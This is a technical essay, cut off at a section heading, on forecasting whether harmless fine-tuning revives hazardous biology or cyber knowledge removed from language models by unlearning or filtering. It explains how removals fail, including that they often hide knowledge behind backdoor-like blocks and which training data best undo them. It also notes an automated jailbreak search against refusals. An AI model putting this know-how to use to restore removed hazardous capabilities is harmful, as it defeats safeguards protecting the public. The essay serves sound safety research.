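# Predicting whether ordinary later training will revive a capability removed from an AI model

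## Capability removal, later training and what a forecast must say

Developers sometimes remove a hazardous skill from an AI model or prevent the model from acquiring it. The skill is usually knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Training usually continues afterward on harmless material, such as medical notes or a company's code base, and in some cases the hazardous skill returns even though the new data doesn't contain it. Developers want to predict which rounds of harmless training will have that effect.

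In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) edited Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, to forget hazardous biology. Its accuracy on a four-choice test of such knowledge fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The edit appears to have worked, but the test results so far do not settle what would happen if a firm selling software to clinics trained the edited model further on medical articles that never mention weapons. The biology score might stay near 31% or climb most of the way back. There is reason to worry about recovery, since Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, revived hazardous answers with text based on public medical articles, and *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports recovery after training on general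 web text.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in small steps so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The *loss* measures how bad the predictions are, and the *gradient* is the direction of weight change that alters the loss fastest. *Pretraining* is the first and longest phase of training, on a very large and general body of text. *Fine-tuning* is any later, shorter phase on narrower data. A *removed capability* is a skill or body of knowledge that a developer has deliberately removed from a model or prevented from forming. *Benign training* is later training for a harmless purpose, on data that contain none of the removed material. *Regrowth* is a rise in the removed capability during benign training, whatever the cause.

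### Ways of removing a capability

*Unlearning* changes the weights of a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. The developer supplies a *forget set*, the data whose influence should be removed, and a *retain set*, the data on which the model should still perform well. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had trained on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch would produce exactly that result, but it usually takes too much compute, so practical methods approximate the result instead.

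The crudest approximation is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set where ordinary training would lower it. The loss has no upper limit, and Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that the updates stay roughly the same size even on an example the model has already forgotten. In their experiments, general ability soon fell to zero and the output became gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

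Their repair, negative preference optimization (NPO), keeps the direction of gradient ascent and fades out the force. For an answer in the forget set, let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives it, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

and differentiating it shows that each example's gradient-ascent step carries the weight $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r = 1$ and the weight is 1, so NPO begins as plain gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely carries a weight of about 0.02. As $\beta$ approaches zero the fading disappears and the method turns back into gradient ascent.

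Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method behind the Zephyr results, changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to later layers. Li and colleagues pick a fairly early layer and train the model so that hazardous text produces activations close to one fixed random direction, scaled up so far that later layers have difficulty processing them. A second term in the loss penalises any change in the activations on harmless text, called the retain set. Training changes the weights of only three layers. RMU worked better when the retain set was general encyclopedia text than when it was harmless text from the same field as the hazardous text, which hints that a removed capability could return. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the risk of relearning the erased knowledge from closely related text.

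Pruning deletes parts of the network. The developer scores weights or neurons by how much they matter for the forget set compared with the retain set, then zeroes those that matter disproportionately for the forget set. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to models that handle more than text. Selective synaptic dampening, a related method, shrinks the weights instead. When Li and colleagues tried it on Zephyr, the biology score fell only to 50.2%, while MMLU dropped to 40.7%. Methods of this family make *selective edits*, concentrated on weights that matter for the removed material. Gradient ascent and NPO, when run over the whole network, tend to make *dense edits*, spread thinly over most weights. RMU falls between the two because it changes few layers but does not select individual weights within them.

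Other approaches act during pretraining. *Pretraining filtering* leaves hazardous material out of the pretraining corpus, which *DETER* (2026) describes as removing the training signal altogether. A filter can drop whole documents or, as in Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), single tokens (words or pieces of words). Localisation keeps the hazardous data but steers what the model learns from them into a reserved group of weights, which the developer later deletes. According to *DETER*, one such method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), can outperform filtering when the labels for hazardous text contain mistakes.

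### Ability and willingness

Unlike capability removal, refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model and changes how the model responds when someone asks for it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both approaches in one model. Beam's developer filtered sexual content and sensitive personal data out of the pretraining corpus. It separately trained a second copy of the model on safety principles, then distilled that copy's behaviour into the final version.

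Li and colleagues ran a small test of the difference on a larger chat model, Yi-34B, with one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. An automated search for text that defeats refusals took under 50 steps to get the ordinary model to answer. After RMU, 2,500 steps of the same search produced only gibberish.

The distinction between removing a capability and suppressing it is less clear in practice than in the definitions. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* concludes from its recovery results that unlearning installs something like a refusal filter and leaves the information in place, and Hu and colleagues also think that current methods mostly suppress outputs. So "removed" describes what the developer intended and what a test showed at the time, but it does not mean that the knowledge is gone.

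The distinction also matters for measurement, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and a conversational test would then show more hazardous answers even if the model's knowledge hadn't changed. The four-choice test used on Zephyr largely avoids this problem. It takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so a habit of refusing in conversation is less likely to hide what the model knows.

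### The benchmarks that recur

Experimenters often use the benchmarks WMDP, TOFU and MUSE. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) used all three in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* to compare the internal effects of twelve unlearning methods.

The Zephyr scores come from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has 3,668 questions written by specialists. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues tested dangerous knowledge indirectly, through questions about its precursors, its components and closely related topics, and removed any they judged sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test, and Zephyr's accuracy on it was close to its score on the public questions both before and after unlearning. A low WMDP score is decent evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, but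 a high score is harder to interpret, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan, or may have memorised the open papers from which many biology questions came.

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, with twenty question-and-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned models on all 200, then set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because these authors are fictional, no earlier training corpus contains them, so an experimenter can build a comparison model that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten.

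In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) had models unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, then scored them on six properties. These include whether the model can still recite passages, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether an outsider could detect that the text was ever in the training data. The results are compared with those of a model retrained without the text. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that the evaluation covers only a very small part of what the model should forget, so much of that material can go untested even when the score is good.

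Results on TOFU's invented authors may not carry over to virology. Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish *untraining*, which removes the influence of particular documents, from *unlearning* in the strict sense, which removes a whole concept or ability. They place TOFU and the MUSE news task nearer to untraining, WMDP with unlearning, and the Harry Potter task between the two. A model probably stores fictional biographies learned in one short fine-tuning run differently from biology learned in many contexts throughout pretraining. WMDP is therefore the closer guide for hazardous skills, but it is also the benchmark for which a comparison model never exposed to the material is hardest to get.

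### Measuring regrowth

The *recovery fraction* is the share of the performance lost to removal that returns after later training:

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{\text{score after later training} - \text{score after removal}}{\text{score before removal} - \text{score after removal}}$$

If removal lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to 30% and a round of benign training raises it to 45%, the recovery fraction is (45 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.5. A fraction of 0 means the removal held, and 1 means all the lost accuracy returned. A model trained on filtered data has no pre-removal score, so the calculation has to use the score of an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

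The recovered fraction is imprecise when the removal lowered the score only a little. With about 1,270 biology questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of roughly 1.3 percentage points, or 0.04 of Zephyr's 32.5-point loss. With the 408 chemistry questions, the standard error is about 2.3 points. That is 0.23 of a ten-point loss, which is too large to distinguish a modest recovery from noise.

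Some published recovery figures use a different formula. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrain the unlearned model and test it on a separate set of the forgotten facts. They divide its accuracy by that of the original model after the same retraining, and found ratios above 88% for facts from pretraining. In the example above, if the original model stayed at 60% after retraining, their ratio would be 45/60 = 0.75. It would be 0.5 even if the edited model had regained nothing, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

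In the example, half of the lost performance has come back, but some of it may be new learning. Medical training teaches biology, which helps any model answer questions about hazardous biology. This is *transfer*, an improvement on one task caused by training on a different one. Its size can be estimated with a *never-learned control*, a comparable model that never had the capability and receives the same later training. If the control rises from 30% to 36%, transfer accounts for six points, or 0.2 of the 30 points lost. The remaining nine points, or 0.3, are revival of something that the removal left in the weights.

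The subtraction assumes that the edited model learns new material as fast as the control does. An edit that damaged the early layers might slow its learning, in which case 0.3 would understate the revival. TOFU and MUSE have most of what such a control needs, since both compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set, but they would still need to put the two models through the same later training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the same later training to protein models with different pretraining data.

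Hu and colleagues instead check that the *relearn set*, the data used for training after removal in an experiment that tests for regrowth, contains no direct answer to any test question. They therefore count a correct answer after this training as relearning rather than new learning. The check rules out copying, but a model could still work out an answer from related facts, which a control would detect.

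The model answers 45% of the questions whatever the split between revival and new learning, so the split doesn't matter to anyone the model could harm, and a safety limit should apply to the total. The developer still needs to know the split because the remedies differ. Revival means that the knowledge was still in the model, and a more thorough removal would have helped. New learning would have happened even in a perfectly cleaned model, and the developer can reduce it only by changing the training data or removing the capability again afterwards.

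### What a forecast has to name

A forecast must specify both the later training and the result it predicts. "This model is robust to fine-tuning" specifies neither, so no particular result would contradict it. A usable forecast might say that if the company trains this checkpoint on these 40,000 anonymised clinic notes, for two passes with its standard recipe, there is a 15% probability that the WMDP biology score will exceed 40% at some point during the run.

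The statement specifies a saved copy of the edited model and not just the removal method, because Ataee and Triantafillou found that the same algorithm changes different models in different ways. It also specifies the dataset and its version, the training recipe, and the length of training. The recipe and length are easy to neglect. *DETER* cites work from 2025 in which stronger fine-tuning settings substantially reduced the durability that earlier papers had reported. A removal that holds up under weak settings may therefore fail under stronger ones on the same data. The forecast uses "at some point" rather than "at the end" because a score can rise early in training and fall again later.

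The capability test needs a fixed question set and a fixed prompt format, because models' scores shift with the wording around a question. It also needs a threshold, to turn the curve of scores over later training into a yes-or-no answer. In the running example, where removal took the score from 60% to 30%, a threshold of 40% means a recovery fraction of one third. The developer should set the threshold before the training run, based on a judgement about risk. Because WMDP has limits as a measure, crossing the threshold should prompt closer examination. Li and colleagues suggest that models scoring above some threshold could go to human experts for testing.

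Forecasts that state a probability can be checked against results. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Of a hundred runs that a forecaster rates at 15%, about fifteen should cross the threshold. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 15% of all runs cross the threshold, a forecaster who answers "15%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between two datasets.

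### Three forecasters

A developer planning its own runs can fill in every item. It has the weights and the data, can run a short trial, and can measure *gradient alignment*, which is how closely a training step on one dataset matches the direction that lowers the loss on another. It can also change the order of training. Li and colleagues leave fine-tuning after unlearning out of their main threat model because a company serving a closed model can always unlearn last, just before release. That is true, but unlearning last may remove some of what the fine-tuning taught. RMU also sharply reduced ordinary knowledge of virology and computer security, and the company may have just trained the model on those subjects.

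A provider that sells fine-tuning sees the training data only when a customer uploads it, so each job needs an automatic forecast that takes little compute. The provider runs enough jobs to check how often the capability returns when the forecast was 15%, which a developer with four large runs a year cannot do. It also keeps the finished model on its own machines, so it can test the model before giving the customer access and catch a revival that the forecast missed.

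Publishers of open weights have the hardest forecast to make, because the people who download the model choose the data and the training recipe, and the publisher cannot recall the weights. A publisher can give probabilities for typical uses, such as a medical or coding fine-tune of ordinary length, or use a *training-free predictor*, a score that estimates durability from the model's weights and activations without a trial training run. Either way, the forecast covers accidental revival by well-meaning users and does not limit what a determined user could do. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the forget set restored the cybersecurity score despite RMU, and they leave relearning in open models as an unsolved problem.

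## How ordinary training can bring a removed capability back

Fine-tuning on the forget set restores a skill because the model learns it again from that data. Harmless data don't cover the removed material, but training on ordinary medical articles, for example, may still raise an edited model's score on hazardous biology. This could happen in three ways, and a forecaster would look for different warning signs in each.

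The removal may have suppressed the skill but left the knowledge in place. If so, the model still works out the answer internally, but a later part of the network keeps it from reaching the output. Training on medical articles doesn't reward the model for keeping that block, so weight changes that help it predict medical text can weaken the block. We call this *unblocking*.

*Repair* happens when the removal has damaged weights that the model uses for both hazardous and harmless knowledge. For example, knowing how a virus enters a cell helps a model answer questions about both vaccines and weapons, so damaging the weights that encode this knowledge lowers performance on both. Later training on medical text restores those weights because they help the model predict that text, and its answers to the weapons questions also improve.

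The training may also build the skill from scratch, through transfer from related harmless material. If a filter kept all the hazardous material out of a model's pretraining data, transfer is the only way later training can produce the skill.

A single training run can involve all of these at once. Comparison with a control model that never learned the capability separates revival, which consists of unblocking and repair, from transfer, because the control has nothing to unblock or repair.

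### Relearning in early neural networks

Hinton and Sejnowski described repair in 1986, decades before anyone wanted to remove hazardous knowledge from a language model. Their chapter was about Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network whose units switch on and off at random. An analysis of repair followed in 1987.

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a small network on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings. After the network had learned them perfectly, they trained it on five new pairs without rehearsing the old ones, which made its performance on the old ones worse. They then retrained it on 50 of the original 100 pairs. Early in this retraining, performance on the other 50 improved almost as much as performance on the rehearsed 50. The result held even when they rehearsed only ten of the original pairs.

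Because the pairings were random, knowing one gave no help in guessing another. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that the knowledge of each pairing lies across many connections, so retraining on a few pairings pushes all the weights back toward the values they had before the interference. They compare it to correcting a camera that someone has knocked out of focus: one photograph of a known scene is enough to estimate the blur, and the same correction then sharpens every other picture. (The "fast weights" of the title are a second, temporary set of weights that they proposed for storing the correction. The effect doesn't depend on them.)

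They also calculated how large the effect should be in a simple linear network whose weights have been altered by random noise. They divided the improvement on pairing B from a small retraining step on A by the improvement from a step of the same size on B itself. In the linear case, this ratio equals the cosine of the angle between the directions of steepest descent for A and B, so it is an early form of gradient alignment. The ratio is zero when the two inputs are at right angles.

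For random strings of zeros and ones the expected ratio is 0.25. That is modest for one pair, but it adds up. With 50 pairings rehearsed, an unrehearsed one gets a quarter-strength push from each of the 50, while a rehearsed one gets a full push from itself and a quarter from each of the other 49:

$$\frac{50 \times 0.25}{1 + 49 \times 0.25} \approx 0.94$$

So the unrehearsed pairings should at first improve 94% as fast as the rehearsed ones. With ten rehearsed pairings, the same formula gives 77%. This benefit shrinks as retraining goes on, and it depends on how the network represents its inputs. When input values centre on zero, random inputs in a large network are nearly at right angles to each other, so rehearsing any one pairing barely improves the others.

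The effect Hinton and Plaut call transfer depends on the network having once known the unrehearsed pairings, so it isn't new learning. In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) distinguish it from ordinary generalisation, in which practice on one set of examples helps with another because the two sets have something in common. Free-lunch learning can occur between sets that don't resemble each other, provided the same connections store both and the network has learned and partly forgotten both. In their extreme example, if the same neurons encoded French and unicycling, someone who had forgotten both could improve their French by practising unicycling. Stone and colleagues had earlier found a milder version in people, who relearned some letter positions on a rearranged keyboard and recovered others they hadn't practised.

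Stone and Jupp proved that, in linear networks with random damage, relearning one set of associations is more likely than not to improve the rest. The probability is 0.68 in a network with two weights, and it approaches 1 as the network grows if the number of associations grows in proportion. The improvement can also last, whereas earlier work had mostly found small, temporary recoveries. If a network has $n$ weights and relearns $n_2$ associations, the error on each unpractised association falls on average by a fraction $n_2/n$. Relearning 90 associations therefore removes an average of 90% of the error on the others in a network of 100 weights, but only 9% in a network of 1,000. Spare weights weaken the effect because random damage can change the weights in directions that relearning those associations does not correct.

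They prove that the expected recovery is smaller if the network learns new associations instead of relearning old ones. Other things being equal, training on a medical dataset that mostly repeats what the model knew before the removal should therefore restore more of the removed capability than training on a dataset full of new findings.

Stone and Jupp's formula gives no number for a language model, because it is hard to say how many of the model's billions of weights are spare in their sense. But the premise of shared storage does seem to hold. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Deeb and Roger ran an experiment close to Hinton and Plaut's on a language model, and found that retraining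 on some forgotten facts brought back others. Repair would produce this result, but so would unblocking.

### A linear model of targeted removal

Random noise describes unlearning poorly because unlearning targets particular knowledge. A small change to the old model accounts for this, and the calculation fits on a page.

A simple example is a network with a single output $y = w \cdot x$, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. The original weights $w_0$ give the right answer $d_1$ for a hazardous input $x_1$ and the right answer $d_2$ for a harmless input $x_2$. Both inputs have length 1, and $c = x_1 \cdot x_2$ is the cosine of the angle between them, a measure of how similar they are. Removal shifts the weights by $-a\,x_1$. An unlearning step that uses only the forget set shifts the weights in this direction, because the gradient of the error on $x_1$ always points along $x_1$.

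After the removal, the two outputs are

$$w \cdot x_1 = d_1 - a, \qquad w \cdot x_2 = d_2 - ac.$$

The hazardous output has fallen by $a$, as intended. The harmless output has fallen by $ac$, though nobody aimed at it.

Now retrain on $x_2$ alone. Each gradient step adds some multiple of $x_2$ to the weights, and the steps stop when the harmless answer is right again. Stone and Jupp prove that gradient descent in a linear network ends at the nearest set of weights that satisfies the retrained associations. Here that means adding exactly $ac\,x_2$, which makes up the missing $ac$. The effect on the hazardous output is

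$$w' \cdot x_1 = d_1 - a + ac\,(x_2 \cdot x_1) = d_1 - a(1 - c^2).$$

Retraining on the harmless input restores a share $c^2$ of the removed output, which is 9% when $c = 0.3$ and 64% when $c = 0.8$. The cosine is squared because similarity determines both how much the removal damages the harmless association and how much of the repair carries back to the hazardous one. If the removal lowers the hazardous output by 10 units and $c = 0.8$, the harmless output drops by 8, and restoring those 8 units raises the hazardous output by 6.4.

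A negative cosine gives the same result. At $c = -0.8$, the removal pushes the harmless output too high, retraining pushes it back down, and the hazardous output still regains 64%. In this respect targeted removal is worse than random noise, after which retraining on one association sometimes hurts the other.

A real dataset holds many harmless items, and their effects add up. If the removal has damaged several harmless associations whose inputs are at right angles to one another, retraining on all of them restores a fraction of the hazardous output equal to the sum of their inputs' squared cosines with $x_1$. Eleven inputs with a cosine of 0.3 would bring back 99% of the output, although each alone brings back 9%. A forecast based on the most similar document in the training set could therefore be far too low. The same rule reproduces Stone and Jupp's fraction. In a network with $n$ weights,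 a random direction has an average squared cosine of $1/n$ with $x_1$, so $n_2$ such directions at right angles to one another restore $n_2/n$ of the output on average.

The model can also take in new material. Suppose that even the original network would have missed the answer to the harmless item by an amount $e$. Training now has to make up $ac + e$, and the hazardous output changes by

$$ac^2 + ce.$$

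The $ac^2$ term is repair, as before. The $ce$ term is transfer, which helps or hurts depending on whether the two answers go together. With $a = 10$ and $c = 0.3$, an $e$ of 5 gives a gain of 0.9 + 1.5 = 2.4 units, while an $e$ of −5 gives 0.9 − 1.5, a loss of 0.6. A never-learned control that misses the new item by the same amount changes by $ce$ alone, so subtracting that change leaves the repair. The formula also accounts for the weaker recovery from fresh associations, because when the new material is unrelated to the old, $ce$ is as likely to hurt as to help, and on average the extra movement adds error.

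### Removal that spares the harmless knowledge

Everything so far depends on the removal having damaged $x_2$. It didn't have to. A more careful edit could shift the weights by

$$-a\,\frac{x_1 - c\,x_2}{1 - c^2},$$

which takes out of $x_1$ the part that lies along $x_2$. The hazardous output still falls by $a$, as a quick multiplication confirms, but the harmless output doesn't move. Retraining on $x_2$ then finds no error to correct, so the gradient is zero, the weights stay where they are, and none of the hazardous output comes back. This holds at $c = 0.8$ just as it does at $c = 0.3$. Similarity alone doesn't cause repair in this model, because there must also be something to repair.

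The careful edit has to move the weights further as the two inputs get closer. The crude edit moved them by $a$, while the careful edit has to move them by $a/\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, which is about 1.7 times as far at $c = 0.8$. The careful edit becomes impossible when the inputs coincide. Some hazardous knowledge may be so close to useful knowledge that no edit can separate them.

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang propose a method for language models that follows much the same logic. Before computing the unlearning update, they remove directions in the model's activations and gradients that many kinds of text share, so the update falls mainly on what is specific to the facts being removed. They argue that this selectivity makes unlearning more robust and less disruptive, as the linear model would predict.

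Most unlearning methods protect harmless knowledge more loosely, through a retain set, and may protect only what that set covers. RMU, for instance, preserved Zephyr's general exam score but damaged its knowledge of ordinary virology. On the linear account, a later fine-tune on encyclopedia articles would have little damage to repair in that model, while one on virology lectures would have a great deal.

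### Where the linear model fails

The prediction that training on spared data restores nothing fails in real networks. In image classifiers, further training on the retain set alone, which is the data unlearning tries to protect, can revive forgotten examples.

One reason is that a language model can score exactly what it did before the removal on a general exam and still change with every batch of general text. The linear network stops learning once its answer is right, but a language model never predicts text perfectly, so its loss stays above zero even on familiar material and each training step keeps moving the weights.

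The greater omission is depth. In a network with one layer of weights, the output is all there is to the knowledge, so lowering the output removes it. With more layers, one part of the network can compute an answer and another can hold it back. The simplest example has a single gate $s$ that multiplies everything the earlier weights $k$ produce:

$$y = s\,(k \cdot x)$$

Suppose that $s$ starts at 1 and the removal turns it down to 0.1. All outputs fall by 90%, but the knowledge in $k$ is untouched. The model is then retrained on a harmless input at right angles to the hazardous one, so $c = 0$ and the linear model predicts no recovery. If training fixes the harmless output by turning $s$ back up to 1, the hazardous output also returns in full, because both inputs pass through the gate.

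No developer would accept a removal this crude, because it ruins everything else the model does. A useful block has to act only on hazardous text. But the weights that implement the block probably also affect how the model processes other text, so training without any hazardous text can still change them.

Similarity is also less stable in a deep network than in the linear model, where $c$ is a fixed property of two inputs. In a deep network, what matters is the similarity between activations and between gradients. Removal changes both, and later training changes them again, so a gradient alignment measured before a long run may be out of date halfway through. The linear model is still a reasonable guide to repair, but it is least reliable when it predicts zero recovery, because it doesn't account for unblocking.

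### Evidence that removal often hides knowledge

How much unblocking matters in practice depends on how often removal leaves the knowledge behind. The clearest early test of the idea that fine-tuning hides old abilities without deleting them came from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023). In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, they studied small toy models whose abilities they knew exactly, in some cases because they had written the ability directly into the weights.

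In one experiment, Jain and colleagues took a network that could count how often a certain letter, say *a*, appears in a string and fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. For some runs, they rigged the strings so that the number of *b*s always exceeded the number of *a*s by the same amount. A network can get every rigged example right by counting *a* as before and adding a constant, without learning to count *b*. They call a thin addition like this a wrapper. The network appears to have swapped one skill for another, but it is still using the old one.

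Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely altered a network's underlying abilities. Instead, it usually added a "wrapper", a small learned change on top of those abilities that often occupied a few weights or neurons. When they trained the networks further on part of the original data, the old ability came back within a few gradient steps. Language models trained on simple children's stories behaved similarly. Jain and colleagues warned that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model on a seemingly unrelated task.

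The revival experiments don't fully support that warning. Their revival data came from the original training set and exercised the old skill, so they resemble relearning more than benign training. The fine-tuning also wasn't designed to erase anything, unlike modern unlearning methods. Finally, a network counted as having a capability if a simple linear readout from some layer gave the right answers. This definition is generous, because a layer can contain information that the network can't use.

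In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied publicly available models from which other groups had tried to remove hazardous knowledge by unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They compared these models' neurons with those of the original models and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. According to a Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) also reports that standard tests can suggest a model has forgotten information that is still recoverable.

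The finding makes unblocking a serious possibility for any removal that a developer has checked only with a multiple-choice score, but it does not mean that the next removal has a 61% chance of being superficial. The 23 models are those that happened to be public, and models made by related methods are not independent trials. In the other nine models, which fell short of that mark, the knowledge may be gone or may lie deeper.

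How easily harmless training undoes the hiding probably depends on how the hiding works. Shone and Dunlap conclude that unlearning which generalises beyond its training examples appears to rely on something like a backdoor, a response that a model gives only when a particular kind of input triggers it. RMU, which scrambles activations on hazardous text, fits that description. Text far from the trigger, such as a company's holiday policy, would leave such a backdoor mostly inactive, so training on it would do little to weaken the block directly. If virology lectures partly set off the trigger, however, the scrambling makes the model predict them badly, and training lowers the loss by weakening the trigger. On this reading, the similarity between the new data and the removed material matters for unblocking as well as for repair, though for a different reason.

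### Telling the routes apart in a training run

In the earlier worked example, revival accounted for nine of the points the edited model gained on hazardous biology. Scores on neighbouring harmless subjects can help show how many of those nine came from repair and how many from unblocking. For example, the removal may also have lowered the model's score on ordinary virology by several points. If the two scores then rise and level off together, repair is the more likely explanation, because in the linear model the hazardous output stops rising once the harmless answers are right again. Unblocking is more likely if the hazardous score jumps within the first few steps while the ordinary virology score barely moves or had never fallen.

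The comparison can mislead if a block also acts on ordinary virology. Such a block would lower both scores, and both would rise together as it weakened, so the scores alone could not distinguish a weakening block from repair.

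## Which harmless data revive removed knowledge in experiments

Several research groups have revived removed knowledge with harmless text, but they disagree about what makes the text effective. One explanation is its subject, in which case articles about flu should restore more knowledge of dangerous viruses than recipes would. More recent work suggests that the explanation is its form, meaning the sentence patterns and question formats it shares with the removed material. A company that screens training data needs to know which explanation is right, because a screen for biology would miss a dataset that resembles the removed material only in form.

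### General articles on the removed subject

Hu and colleagues made two open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, unlearn the hazardous biology and cybersecurity texts that come with WMDP. They picked 15 WMDP questions, looked up public articles related to each one, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They checked that the paragraphs didn't answer any of the test questions, then trained the unlearned models on them.

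The test used 70 WMDP questions without the answer choices, so the models had to write their own answers, and another language model graded each answer from 1 to 10. In one set of runs, Zephyr averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after unlearning with gradient ascent, and 5.2 after training on the background paragraphs. That is a recovery fraction of (5.2 − 1.67) / (5.92 − 1.67) = 0.83. NPO lowered the score to 1, the lowest possible, and the same kind of training raised it to 5.08, which is also a recovery fraction of 0.83.

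These runs made the unlearning edit with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Hu and colleagues found such edits particularly easy to reverse. Edits to the whole network didn't last either. When they were made with gradient ascent, later training raised the average grade from 1.27 to 6.2.

The fraction of 0.83 is probably higher than an ordinary fine-tune would produce. Hu and colleagues chose the articles by looking at test questions, which a clinic assembling its own notes wouldn't do. They ran no never-learned control on this task, so some of the gain may be transfer. The grader also marks the quality of an answer, and the unlearned models wrote partly garbled text, which earns a low mark whatever the model knows, so some of the rise may just reflect a return to fluent English.

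Their Harry Potter result is harder to explain as new learning. They trained a model until it had memorised an excerpt from one of the novels, unlearned the excerpt, and then trained the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione that GPT-4 had written. Given the first half of a passage from the excerpt, the model again produced text much closer to the real second half, especially after unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO. General facts about the characters can't teach the exact wording of a novel, so the wording must have survived in the weights.

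Hu and colleagues built a toy case to see what links the new text to the old. They trained a model on lists of common first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", made it forget the lists, and retrained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never appeared in the retraining text. The retrained model produced the pair more often when the original lists had associated the two names more strongly. It did so in every test when those lists had contained the pair seven times, in 23% of tests with three occurrences, and in none with one.

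They then varied the retraining text. The truncated lists revived the pair every time, lists of English women's names did so 20% of the time, and both gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so 9% of the time. Hu and colleagues conclude that related text works better, but the text's format could also explain the results. The lists of women's names share the layout of the forgotten lists but not their content, and they revived the pair more often than the Japanese text, which contains the crucial word in an unfamiliar setting.

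### Training on some of the removed facts

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the weights would look the same had the fact been different. For example, if someone can work out from the unlearned weights that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949, the information is still there.

They divided the removed facts into five parts of 157 questions each, retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. The facts have to be independent, so that learning some doesn't help with the others. For example, the year of one twentieth-century event doesn't reveal the year of another. They ran the same test on a version of WMDP with fewer overlapping questions, and on groups of MMLU subjects that have little in common. In each case, accuracy on the fifth part returned close to its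 original level. Their main results cover only edits that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%, so regained fluency explains little of this recovery.

However, the retraining is only partly benign. It leaves out the tested facts, but the other four parts also belong to the forget set, so the WMDP run trains on hazardous questions and answers that no harmless dataset would include. Deeb and Roger also tried several learning rates and reported the one that gave the highest accuracy on the tested facts. Their results therefore show how much knowledge an edit left in the weights, but are weaker evidence of how much of it a medical fine-tune would revive.

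These results weaken the case that data revive removed knowledge because they share its topic. In the MMLU version, the knowledge came back even though the retraining subjects had little to do with the tested subject. The retraining and tested subjects did share a multiple-choice format, and the same edit had removed knowledge of both.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, think ordinary unlearning builds a single block shared by everything in the forget set, so training on any part of the set weakens the block for all of it. They tried to make a model with several blocks by splitting the material into parts A, B and C and removing them in stages. The first stage removes A while preserving B and C, the second removes A and B while preserving C, and the last removes all three.

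With ordinary RMU on Zephyr, retraining on the questions in any one part of WMDP raised accuracy on each of the others to between 39% and 46%. With layered RMU, recovery varied by part. Retraining on part A raised accuracy on part C to 50%, but retraining on C left A at 26%, about the same as guessing. Layering a simplified form of NPO in the same way gave more even protection, and every part recovered to between 40% and 45%, compared with 47% to 54% without layering.

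The gap between 50% and 26% is a problem for forecasting regrowth from the data alone. Qian and colleagues assigned questions to the three parts at random, so a score for the similarity of A and C would be the same in both directions. The difference comes from the order in which the edit removed the parts, which a forecaster could learn only from the model's history or its weights.

Qian and colleagues don't test harmless fine-tuning, but they suspect that layering would make related data barely more effective than unrelated data at reviving removed knowledge.

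### The case for topic

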